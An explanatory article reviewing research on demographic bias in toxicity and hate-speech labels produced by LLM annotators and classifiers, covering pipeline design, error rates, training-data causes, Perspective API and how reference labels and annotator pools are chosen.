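# Demographic bias in toxicity labels produced by large language models: testing, correction and monitoring

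## How LLM annotation pipelines produce toxicity labels

A toxicity label records whether a piece of text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Social media companies, researchers and AI developers attach these labels to millions of comments, posts and chatbot replies. They used to rely on paid human annotators or on small classifiers trained for this one task. Many now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They write an instruction asking for a label, send it to the model with each text, and collect the answers. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator. The annotation pipeline is the whole process, from choosing the texts to using the labels.

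The labels show demographic bias when they depend on which group a text mentions or hints at. For example, two comments may receive different labels even though they are identical except that one says "Christians" and the other "Muslims". The model sometimes labels a harmless remark about a group as toxic, or an attack on the group as harmless. These errors are easy to miss because most labels are right and hardly anyone rereads the texts.

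### Toxicity, hate speech and what resembles them

A toxic comment is commonly defined as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, uses this definition. Hate speech is a narrower category that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, race or gender. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes UNESCO's wording, "on the basis of who they are".

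"You are human garbage" is toxic but is not hate speech, because it does not target a protected group. LLMs tend to confuse the two. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four current models to find the hate speech in HateCheck, a published suite of 3,728 short test cases. All four models gave the wrong answer on 26 cases. In 24 of those, they labelled personal abuse or attacks on targets outside the protected groups as hate. Flagging these cases would have been correct in a pipeline for labelling toxicity.

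Texts that involve a demographic group are also easy to confuse because very different texts share a vocabulary. An attack on a group may use slurs or be implicit. Hartmann and colleagues cite a sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. A neutral mention, such as "my brother is gay", names a group without attacking it. Counter-speech repeats or echoes hateful language to oppose it. A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is an insult that members of the insulted group have adopted for their own use.

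Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs are hard to label because they use the words of an attack for the opposite purpose. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash mislabelled 27 of 173 cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its written explanations, the model mentioned the quotation but still counted the phrase against the text. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, raised 13 false alarms on texts about Black people, 8 of them on reclaimed slurs. Human moderators also struggle with such content. Boicel recounts how Meta removed an Instagram post showing Arabic homophobic slurs, although the user did not intend to incite hate. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal, and the debate lasted a year.

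Text in a group's dialect can hint at who is writing without mentioning any group. The spelling, grammar and word choice of African American English are group cues of this kind. Earlier studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that hate speech classifiers associated such surface features with hate. A classifier that does this can flag a post about football or the weather as hateful because of its dialect.

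### One comment, stage by stage

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study of hate speech detectors. One of the texts that detectors had wrongly flagged begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". The writer adds that being straight sucks and that they are glad to be gay. The comment is harmless and a little cheeky, so it makes a good test case for an annotation pipeline.

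The pipeline starts with sampling, when someone decides which texts to label. A moderation team that examines only posts reported by users will get a much more toxic sample than a researcher who searches a platform for the word "gay". An error rate measured on one sample may be a poor guide to the error rate on the other.

The comment then goes to the model inside a prompt. Some prompts give little or no definition of the concept being measured. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, cite a published prompt for labeling posts as offensive or not, using 1 or 0, that doesn't define "offensive". It doesn't specify, for example, whether a joke at the expense of straight people counts. Desai and colleagues examined 50 measurement tasks in leading social science journals. In 29 of them, the researchers described the concept with only a word or short phrase. Only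 four tasks had detailed criteria for what to include and exclude.

The much fuller prompt in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) defines profanity, identity-based negativity, insults and threats, and asks the model to estimate what percentage of a given demographic group would call the comment toxic. It defines identity-based negativity as negative, discriminatory or hateful language directed at a group. The comment should fall outside that definition, though a strict reader might apply it to the line about being straight. Desai and colleagues also cite work in which detailed definitions sometimes lowered a model's performance.

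Wang and Song asked the model for a structured record with a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short rationale. The model generates the confidence as text, just as it generates the rationale, and at that point nobody has checked the number against anything.

A small program turns the LLM's answer into a stored label, a step known as parsing. Becker and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label texts as hate, non-hate or not applicable. On their new collection of texts, it returned something else 124 times. They labelled those cases by hand and found 70 hate, 45 non-hate and 9 not applicable, so discarding them would have removed more hate than non-hate. Desai and colleagues found one study that discarded any text that triggered the provider's content filter, and another that resubmitted the prompt until the model returned a number. If comments about gay people trigger a filter more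 often than comments about other subjects, discarding them skews the dataset before anyone calculates an error rate. Only 4 of the 27 papers in their survey explained how the researchers had extracted labels from the output.

When the output is a score, someone must also choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. A threshold that works well for a whole collection can work poorly for one group within it. For each detector, Becker and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful texts caught. At that setting, Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that is now closing down, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts in the category for gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about six in seven flags were wrong. Becker and colleagues suspect that the history of "gay" as an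 insult contributed. They also blame their own thresholds, because the pattern disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results.

Human review comes next, and reviewers see only a fraction of the labels. A common approach is to send them the cases where the model reports low confidence. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which Wang and Song found varies a good deal between models. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well for GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, but 84% of MiniMax's errors carried a confidence of 0.9 or more. If MiniMax had flagged the comment about being glad to be gay, reviewers would probably not have seen it.

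### Where the labels go

Once the model has labelled a comment, later steps use the label without the comment. If the model wrongly flags a cheerful remark by a gay person as toxic, the remark is counted in a research dataset as hostility towards gay people, and a platform may remove the post.

AI developers also use the labels to filter training text for new models and to score finished models on the toxicity of their output. Becker and colleagues note that OpenAI cleaned data for GPT-4 with its own Moderation API. A filter that flags text for containing the word "gay" would remove ordinary writing by and about gay people. For scoring models, Perspective API has long been a standard tool. If it mislabels friendly sentences about a group as toxic, models that produce them get worse scores. The choice of annotator can also skew comparisons between models. OpenAI's newest moderation model performed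 best when GPT-5-mini supplied the reference answers, and Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI developed both.

LLM annotation is spreading in research from a small base. Desai and colleagues found that 27 of 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and late 2025 used an LLM to measure a social concept, 25 of them to annotate or code data. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) narrowed 955 journal records on LLMs to 56 articles that had used one as a research tool. Journals lag behind practice, however, and the methodological literature mostly favours LLM annotation. Of 93 papers that Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Large Language Model Hacking*, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) describe its adoption among political scientists as rapid.

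Content moderation has adopted LLMs faster. In May 2025, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report that Meta saw LLMs outperforming people in some policy areas. Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI in content enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools are built on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, and Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers before deploying it.

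Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests by the summer, with nine in ten planned for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down acceptable posts (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). These accounts could both be true, because mistakes can fall by 13% on average and still increase on posts about a particular group. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces new research on how platforms should use these models.

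### Two error rates

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline labels 1,000 comments that mention gay people. Human annotators have judged 900 of them harmless and 100 toxic, and these judgements are the reference labels.

| | Pipeline flags the text | Pipeline does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless (900)** | 90 (over-flagging) | 810 |
| **Toxic (100)** | 80 | 20 (under-flagging) |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the pipeline flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a modest false positive rate can make a large share of the flags wrong when most texts are harmless. In this example, 90 of the pipeline's 170 flags were wrong. Its overall accuracy of 89% obscures this problem, and a pipeline that never flagged anything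 would reach 90%.

Over-flagging harms people who write about a group, often its own members, and people who write in its dialect. They lose posts and reach, and some respond by censoring themselves; Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found this among people who post about disability. Under-flagging leaves the targets of abuse exposed to it, and some leave the platform. In a study that uses the labels as data, these errors distort the counts. Wang and Song's four models all exceeded 95% on balanced accuracy, which gives harmless and hateful texts equal weight. Yet the miss rate of one model, Hy4 Preview, was 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about other groups. A researcher who used it to compare kinds of hate speech would undercount misogyny.

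### Classifiers, prompted models and guard models

A purpose-built toxicity classifier, such as Perspective API, learns from a large set of texts that people have labelled and returns scores for a fixed list of categories. Its definition of toxicity comes from its training examples, so a user who disagrees with that definition can do little except change the score threshold.

A prompted LLM takes its definition of toxicity from the prompt, which the user can rewrite in a minute. According to Baumann and colleagues, the labels can also change with each of several other decisions, including the choice of model, the settings for generating text and the rule for turning output into categories. Two careful teams can therefore easily build pipelines that label the same text differently.

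A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained further to check text, typically chatbot users' messages and the chatbot's replies, against a safety policy. Some guard models use a built-in list of harms, and others use a policy that the operator supplies. Boicel reports that OpenAI advertised GPT-4, a general-purpose model, for similar work, saying it could interpret long policy documents and adapt immediately when they changed. If a written policy doesn't cover a case, such as reclaimed slurs, the model relies on what it learned in training.

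Prompted LLMs are not clearly better or worse than classifiers. On the original study's texts, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.865, compared with 0.864 for TweetHate, the best classifier that Becker and colleagues list. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful texts and TweetHate caught 81%, but 18% of GPT-5-mini's flags were wrong, compared with 11% of TweetHate's. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts as hate that the human annotators had labelled harmless, and 270 texts as harmless that they had labelled hateful.

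### Beyond toxicity

Researchers use the same kind of pipeline to label aggression, sentiment, stance (whether a writer is for or against something) and the framing of news. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers the last three. When texts are about people, the group mentioned can affect the label in any of these tasks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested for this effect in ratings of several aspects of hatefulness, estimating whether each model was stricter or more lenient than expected for each targeted group. The difference was statistically significant in 82 of 126 pairings of a model with a group, and Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to the target's identity.

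## Where group bias in the labels comes from and how it spreads

Researchers found group bias in toxicity labels well before anyone used LLMs as annotators. Early classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's own staff reported the problem, and their explanation holds even if every comment was labelled correctly.

### Identity terms in abusive text

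*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. These figures imply that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation gives about 19% for "Muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual".

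A model trained on these comments can reduce its errors by treating "gay" as a sign of abuse. The word appears in many insults and few ordinary remarks, so training rarely penalises this shortcut. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made the model more likely to label "I am a gay man" as toxic.

To test this explanation, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, enough to bring each term's toxic share into line with the rest of the collection at each comment length. They gave a control model 4,620 random passages instead. The models then scored 77,000 artificial sentences that put many identity terms into the same friendly and hostile templates. The rebalanced model reached an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one) of 0.960, compared with 0.952 for the original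 and 0.946 for the control. Its performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain is modest, but it didn't come from extra data alone, since the control scored lower than the original.

LLMs are trained on much more varied text than arguments on Wikipedia, so their training data includes more passing uses of "gay". That may weaken the word's association with toxicity without removing it. The false alarms on reclaimed slurs in Wang and Song's tests seem to reflect the same kind of association, although those tests can't show where the models learned it.

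### What annotators bring to the labels

Some labels are wrong to begin with. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

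They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared each classifier's errors on African American English with its errors on White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans.

| Training collection | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The percentages are false positive rates, calculated on tweets to which the crowdworkers had not given that label. If the crowdworkers called some harmless tweets offensive, flags on those tweets count as correct, so the real rates could be higher. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier trained on the smaller collection matched the crowdworkers' labels on 94.3% of the African American English tweets and 87.5% of the White-aligned ones, probably because so many of the African American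 English tweets were labeled "offensive" that flagging nearly all of them produced high accuracy.

The bias carried over to new text. Among 56 million other tweets, those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". In a separate collection of tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely as tweets by white users to be labelled offensive.

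These figures don't prove that the crowdworkers misjudged the tweets. The smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. That search probably pulled in many tweets with reclaimed slurs, regardless of who labeled them later. Sap and colleagues also assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. Their stronger evidence is a small experiment in which new annotators rated African American English tweets as less offensive when they knew the dialect.

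Vocabulary seems to matter more than grammar. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained newer classifiers on the same two collections and ran them on 50,000 tweets in African American English. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they substituted milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share that the first classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. Tweets with distinctive grammar, such as "he be" for a habitual action, were flagged about as often as the rest. The researchers identified this grammar by searching for listed words and phrases, so they could have missed an effect of subtler constructions. The substitutions were also imperfect, since only 78% of 50 reworded tweets they checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

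The annotators' instructions determine whether flagging a friendly tweet with a swear word is an error. Harris and colleagues explain that in the smaller collection, "offensive" covered any text with profanity, harmful or not. When a classifier trained on that collection flags such a tweet, the flag is consistent with its labels. But anyone who uses the classifier to detect disrespect will over-flag a dialect in which some of these words are routine. Jigsaw's labels had a similar flaw. Its public definition of a toxic comment requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the instructions let annotators apply the label on either ground alone, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

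Annotators' opinions of a group also affect how they label posts about it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups for friendliness, intelligence and similar traits. The participants then labelled 56 posts about those groups from the social network Gab. Each extra point for a group's competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about it. The effect is small, and experts had disagreed on the posts used. The result suggests that annotators under-flag hatred of groups they consider less competent.

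The pattern reversed in a larger collection of 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. Here the researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words for competence in a statistical model of Wikipedia text. Posts about groups with a weaker association were more likely to be labelled as hate. The annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training may have made them alert to attacks on these groups. Posts about these groups may also have contained more attacks, which would be the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia.

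Classifiers trained on this collection gave more false hate labels to posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. For missed hate, the direction of the association varied among the three types of classifier. Two types used BERT and RoBERTa, language models already trained on large amounts of general text. The third only counted and weighted words. It had no earlier training from which to absorb stereotypes, so the labelled posts alone must be enough to produce the pattern in false hate labels. The association with competence was strongest for BERT and weakest for the word-counter, so earlier training may add to the bias, but the classifiers differed in too many other ways to be sure.

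### Text that never reaches the model

LLM annotators are first trained on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers usually clean this text beforehand. One crude method is to drop every page that contains a word on a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) describes the list used for C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The list was first made to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" and some reclaimed slurs.

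Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic detector to count documents in African American English in C4 with and without this filter. They found 447,032 among 395 million documents without it and 280,604 among 365 million with it. The filter therefore removed about 37% of the documents identified as African American English but only about 8% of the whole collection. It also changed the mix of grammatical features in what was left, making sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much less prominent.

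The detector is unreliable, though. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it found, and even among those it rated most likely to be African American English, they saw features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Some of the 37% is therefore probably not African American English, and the dialect's true share of the text is likely to be smaller than the detector's counts suggest. Those counts put it at only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in the collections that weren't restricted to educational text. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English, especially in song lyrics and social media posts.

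In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) directly tested how removing this text affects a model. They trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. They then measured each model's loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

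Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text tested, but more for some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised that loss the most. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

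A model that predicts a community's language poorly may also label it poorly, but Welbl and colleagues didn't test this directly. Their closest test was to train a toxicity detector on the internal representations of two of the models. Its F1 was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one, so removing toxic text made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. They didn't report that drop by group, so we can only infer how much of an LLM annotator's group bias comes from pretraining filters.

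### Safety training

After pretraining, developers train chatbots to avoid harmful output. If this training makes a model cautious about race, religion and sexuality, the model could easily label a text toxic because its subject is sensitive. This is a common suspicion, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods of making the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments. The others steered or screened its output using a second model trained on labelled comments. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority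 groups. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers who compared the detoxified models' writing with ordinary GPT-2's also found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when given the start of a tweet in African American English. Xu and colleagues mention a commercial example, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

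Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Toxic labels were disproportionately common on comments containing African American English or minority identity terms, partly because crowdworkers misread the dialect and partly because so much abuse is aimed at minorities. If this explanation is right, safety training mainly passes on the problems that Dixon and Sap found in labelled data rather than causing bias separately.

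Current safety training works differently from these methods, and Xu and colleagues tested how models write, not how they label text. A model can avoid a subject when writing and still recognise that a sentence about it is harmless. A direct test would give the same texts to one model before and after safety training and compare false positive rates by group. The pattern of errors would also help identify the cause. General caution should produce false alarms on "heterosexual" and "Christian" as well as "gay" and "Muslim", whereas a learned association with abuse should produce them mostly on the words that abusers use.

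Developers can also filter a model's output when it runs, but the usual measures barely show how this affects a group. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's outputs, it can't raise the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by more than −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. If a filter accepts one output in a hundred and the texts are 100 tokens long, the limit is about 0.05, compared with the model's loss of around 2.4 on ordinary web text. A filter could therefore reject every sentence about female actors without changing the loss much, so a small loss gap between groups is weak evidence that a model treats them alike.

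### One tool as labeller, filter and judge

Each of these biases would be easier to find if researchers checked models against an independent standard. For years, many instead used Perspective API at several stages of the same process. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 223 papers that used it. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text, 61 to help evaluate language models and 50 to study online discussion, while 83 compared it with other detectors. Researchers also turned its scores into training labels for new classifiers.

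If Perspective scores the harmless comment that begins "Gay people are awesome" above the threshold, the error could spread to later models and tests. A developer who filters a corpus with Perspective discards the comment and similar remarks, so the next model is trained on fewer of them. A researcher who uses the scores as labels trains a new classifier to treat the comment as toxic. If the researcher then tests that classifier on a benchmark that Perspective also labelled, flagging the comment counts as correct, and a better classifier that recognises it as harmless is marked wrong. The researcher sees high agreement with the benchmark and has no reason to look further.

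Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that this arrangement amplifies errors as well as hiding them. They base this on a literature search and qualitative evidence, and haven't measured the size of the effect. Welbl and colleagues measured part of it by comparing Perspective's scores for their models' output with human ratings. After strong detoxification, most passages that Perspective still scored highly were harmless according to the raters. With the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the passages scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

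Perspective and human raters also gave different results on dialect. Welbl and colleagues gave the heavily filtered model the beginnings of tweets and had it write 25 continuations of each. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters, judging 100 samples for each dialect, found similar and very low toxicity in both. A developer who had only Perspective's scores might have filtered the training text even more heavily to close the gap, and so worsened the model's predictions for the dialect it already predicted worst.

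Outsiders cannot tell which cause lies behind Perspective's own bias, because Jigsaw published little about who its annotators were, which texts they saw or how they worked. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues conclude that users could measure the tool's disparities but not explain them, and even the measurements could change because Jigsaw retrained the model without notice. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much, including the "I am a gay man" failure, so closed competitors may be no better.

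Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, but its labels will remain in use. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. LLM annotators can also pass bias on to classifiers trained on their labels. Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3 falsely flag African American English more often than standard English, according to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository. If GPT-4 also supplied the reference labels for testing those classifiers, many of these errors would count as correct answers. Labels made by people without the model's help would reveal the errors, unless those people misread the dialect in the same way.

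## Deciding what counts as a correct label, and by whose judgement

Nobody can calculate a false positive rate without first deciding which texts are harmless. People often disagree about this, especially when a text concerns race, religion or sexuality. Whoever builds a set of reference labels must define toxicity, choose annotators and decide what to do when they disagree. Each choice can change a pipeline's error rates even if the pipeline's labels stay the same.

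### Writing the definition

An annotator deciding whether a comment is toxic might report a personal reaction, apply a written rule or predict how other people would react. These approaches can give different answers. *From Fallback to Frontline* describes a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", which 89% of non-binary annotators found toxic. Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of them would, reasoning that the comment attacked men, not non-binary people. The model had applied a rule about who was targeted, while the annotators had apparently reacted to the hostile tone.

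The right approach depends on what the labels are for. A platform that enforces a policy needs annotators who apply that policy. A researcher measuring how much hostility gay people meet online needs to know how gay people react to the posts.

The people and the LLM should also work from the same definition. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reused posts that people had labelled under a narrow definition of hate speech, but asked LLMs about the broader category of toxicity. Some of the disagreement they found on those posts probably comes from the difference in definitions.

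Annotators also need a way to say that they can't tell. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, studied a hate speech dataset with an "unclear" label between hateful and not hateful. When they removed the "unclear" labels, the typical level of disagreement among annotators fell to 7.7% of its original value. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who were sure and people who weren't, and a dataset without an "unclear" option wouldn't record it.

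### Choosing the annotators

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third were neutral.

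On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 4.3% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and the difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18.0% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 28.6% lower than the African American pool's.

Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean toxicity rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. One commenter complained that a news story had left out that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter predicted sarcastically that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally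 ill, not a terrorist, because he was white. All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did.

Of the comments with such large gaps, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with about 50% of comments where the pools' average ratings were identical. With only five raters per pool, some large gaps would occur by chance, and the study had no second control pool from which to estimate how many.

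Raters from one minority can't simply stand in for raters from another. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each rater pool's labels. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels was better than the control pool's at ranking harmless comments containing "muslim" below toxic comments without the word, but worse at the same task for "gay" and "queer".

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) looked at many more groups in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. Their dataset contains 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to 39,565 social media posts. They paired each annotator trait with each target of hate, such as older annotators with posts about women. For each pair, they compared the labels from annotators with the trait to those everyone else gave the same posts. They found a statistically significant difference in 900 of 1,950 pairs, although most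 differences were mild.

Teenagers, young adults and atheists tended to label less content as hate, while middle-aged, older and religious annotators tended to label more. Annotators were slightly more alert to hatred of their own group, but not consistently. Of 29 traits that an annotator and a target could share, 16 showed a significant difference between annotators who shared the trait and those who didn't, and for six of those 16, the group's own members labelled less hate than outsiders did. The study compared groups of annotators only with each other, so it doesn't show which were right.

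### Taking a majority vote or keeping the disagreement

Most datasets reduce three to five labels per text to a single majority label. This works badly when opinion is divided. Suppose that 40% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic. A random panel of five would produce a toxic majority about 32% of the time. A pipeline that labels the comment harmless would therefore be marked wrong about a third of the time, depending only on which annotators were on the panel.

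*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that raters split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on around a quarter of the conversations they judged. Some raters were also inconsistent with themselves. Of 19 people who rated some conversations in two separate phases, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times.

A majority vote also favours whichever group supplies most of the annotators. If one annotator in eight is Black, Black annotators will almost never form a majority, even on texts about Black people. A team that keeps every annotator's label can check for this later and apply a different rule, such as giving members of the targeted group the deciding vote.

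### Whose judgements LLM annotators reproduce

When people disagree about a text, a single label from an LLM matches the judgement of only some of them. Three studies published in 2025 tested whether LLM labels tend to agree more with white annotators, and reached different conclusions.

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings with those of different demographic groups. The human ratings came from POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 ratings in which a representative sample of Americans judged how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were. Nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Most gave ratings that were closer to the average among White annotators than to the averages among Black or Asian annotators. For offensiveness,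 only one model's ratings were significantly closer to those of one gender.

Brown and colleagues found no consistent preference for any group's labels. They had three models label texts from four datasets using three prompts, then compared each of the 75,223 resulting labels with each individual annotator's label. The models agreed slightly more with white annotators on POPQUORN but slightly more with non-white annotators on NLPositionality, whose annotators were volunteers. The estimated probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The researchers concluded that under-representing particular groups' views "is not a substantial concern".

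Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, used five datasets with about 220,000 annotations, again with three models. They correlated each model's labels with the average label from each group. The results for gender and for Asian and Hispanic annotators changed from one dataset to the next, but all three models correlated less with Black annotators than with White annotators in every dataset. These are the figures for GPT-4o mini:

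| Dataset | Black annotators' share | Correlation with Black annotators | Correlation with White annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 7% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 13% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Part of this gap probably comes from the different number of ratings from each group. POPQUORN has about nine offensiveness ratings per comment, so a typical comment has roughly seven from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of seven ratings varies less than a single rating, so a model's prediction will tend to be closer to it even if the two groups hold identical views. Sun and colleagues did find more variation in the scores from Black and Asian annotators. The absence of a gender gap in offensiveness also fits this explanation,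 since POPQUORN has similar numbers of men and women.

Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the LLM with individual annotators, as did Alipour and colleagues in a second analysis. The gap shrank but did not disappear. An LLM's odds of matching a Black annotator were about 7% lower than its odds of matching a White one, and about 11% lower after adjusting for other influences.

Those other influences mattered much more than race. One was how much the annotators disagreed about a text. The odds of a match were about 83% lower for a fairly contested text (one standard deviation above average disagreement) than for a fairly clear one (one standard deviation below). Some of this is unavoidable, because a single label can't match people who contradict each other. Another influence was how readily an annotator found things offensive. The models matched the more sensitive annotators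 more often, which Alipour and colleagues link to the models' tendency to rate texts as offensive. If a dataset gives one group more of the contested texts, or recruits its more sensitive members, LLMs will appear biased towards or against that group. This could explain why the direction of the bias changed between datasets.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers group the annotators. Brown and colleagues put everyone who wasn't White into one category. In Alipour and colleagues' results for NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini's correlation was similar with Asian (0.65) and White (0.66) annotators, but much lower with Black annotators (0.41). Combining Asian and Black annotators would hide most of that difference.

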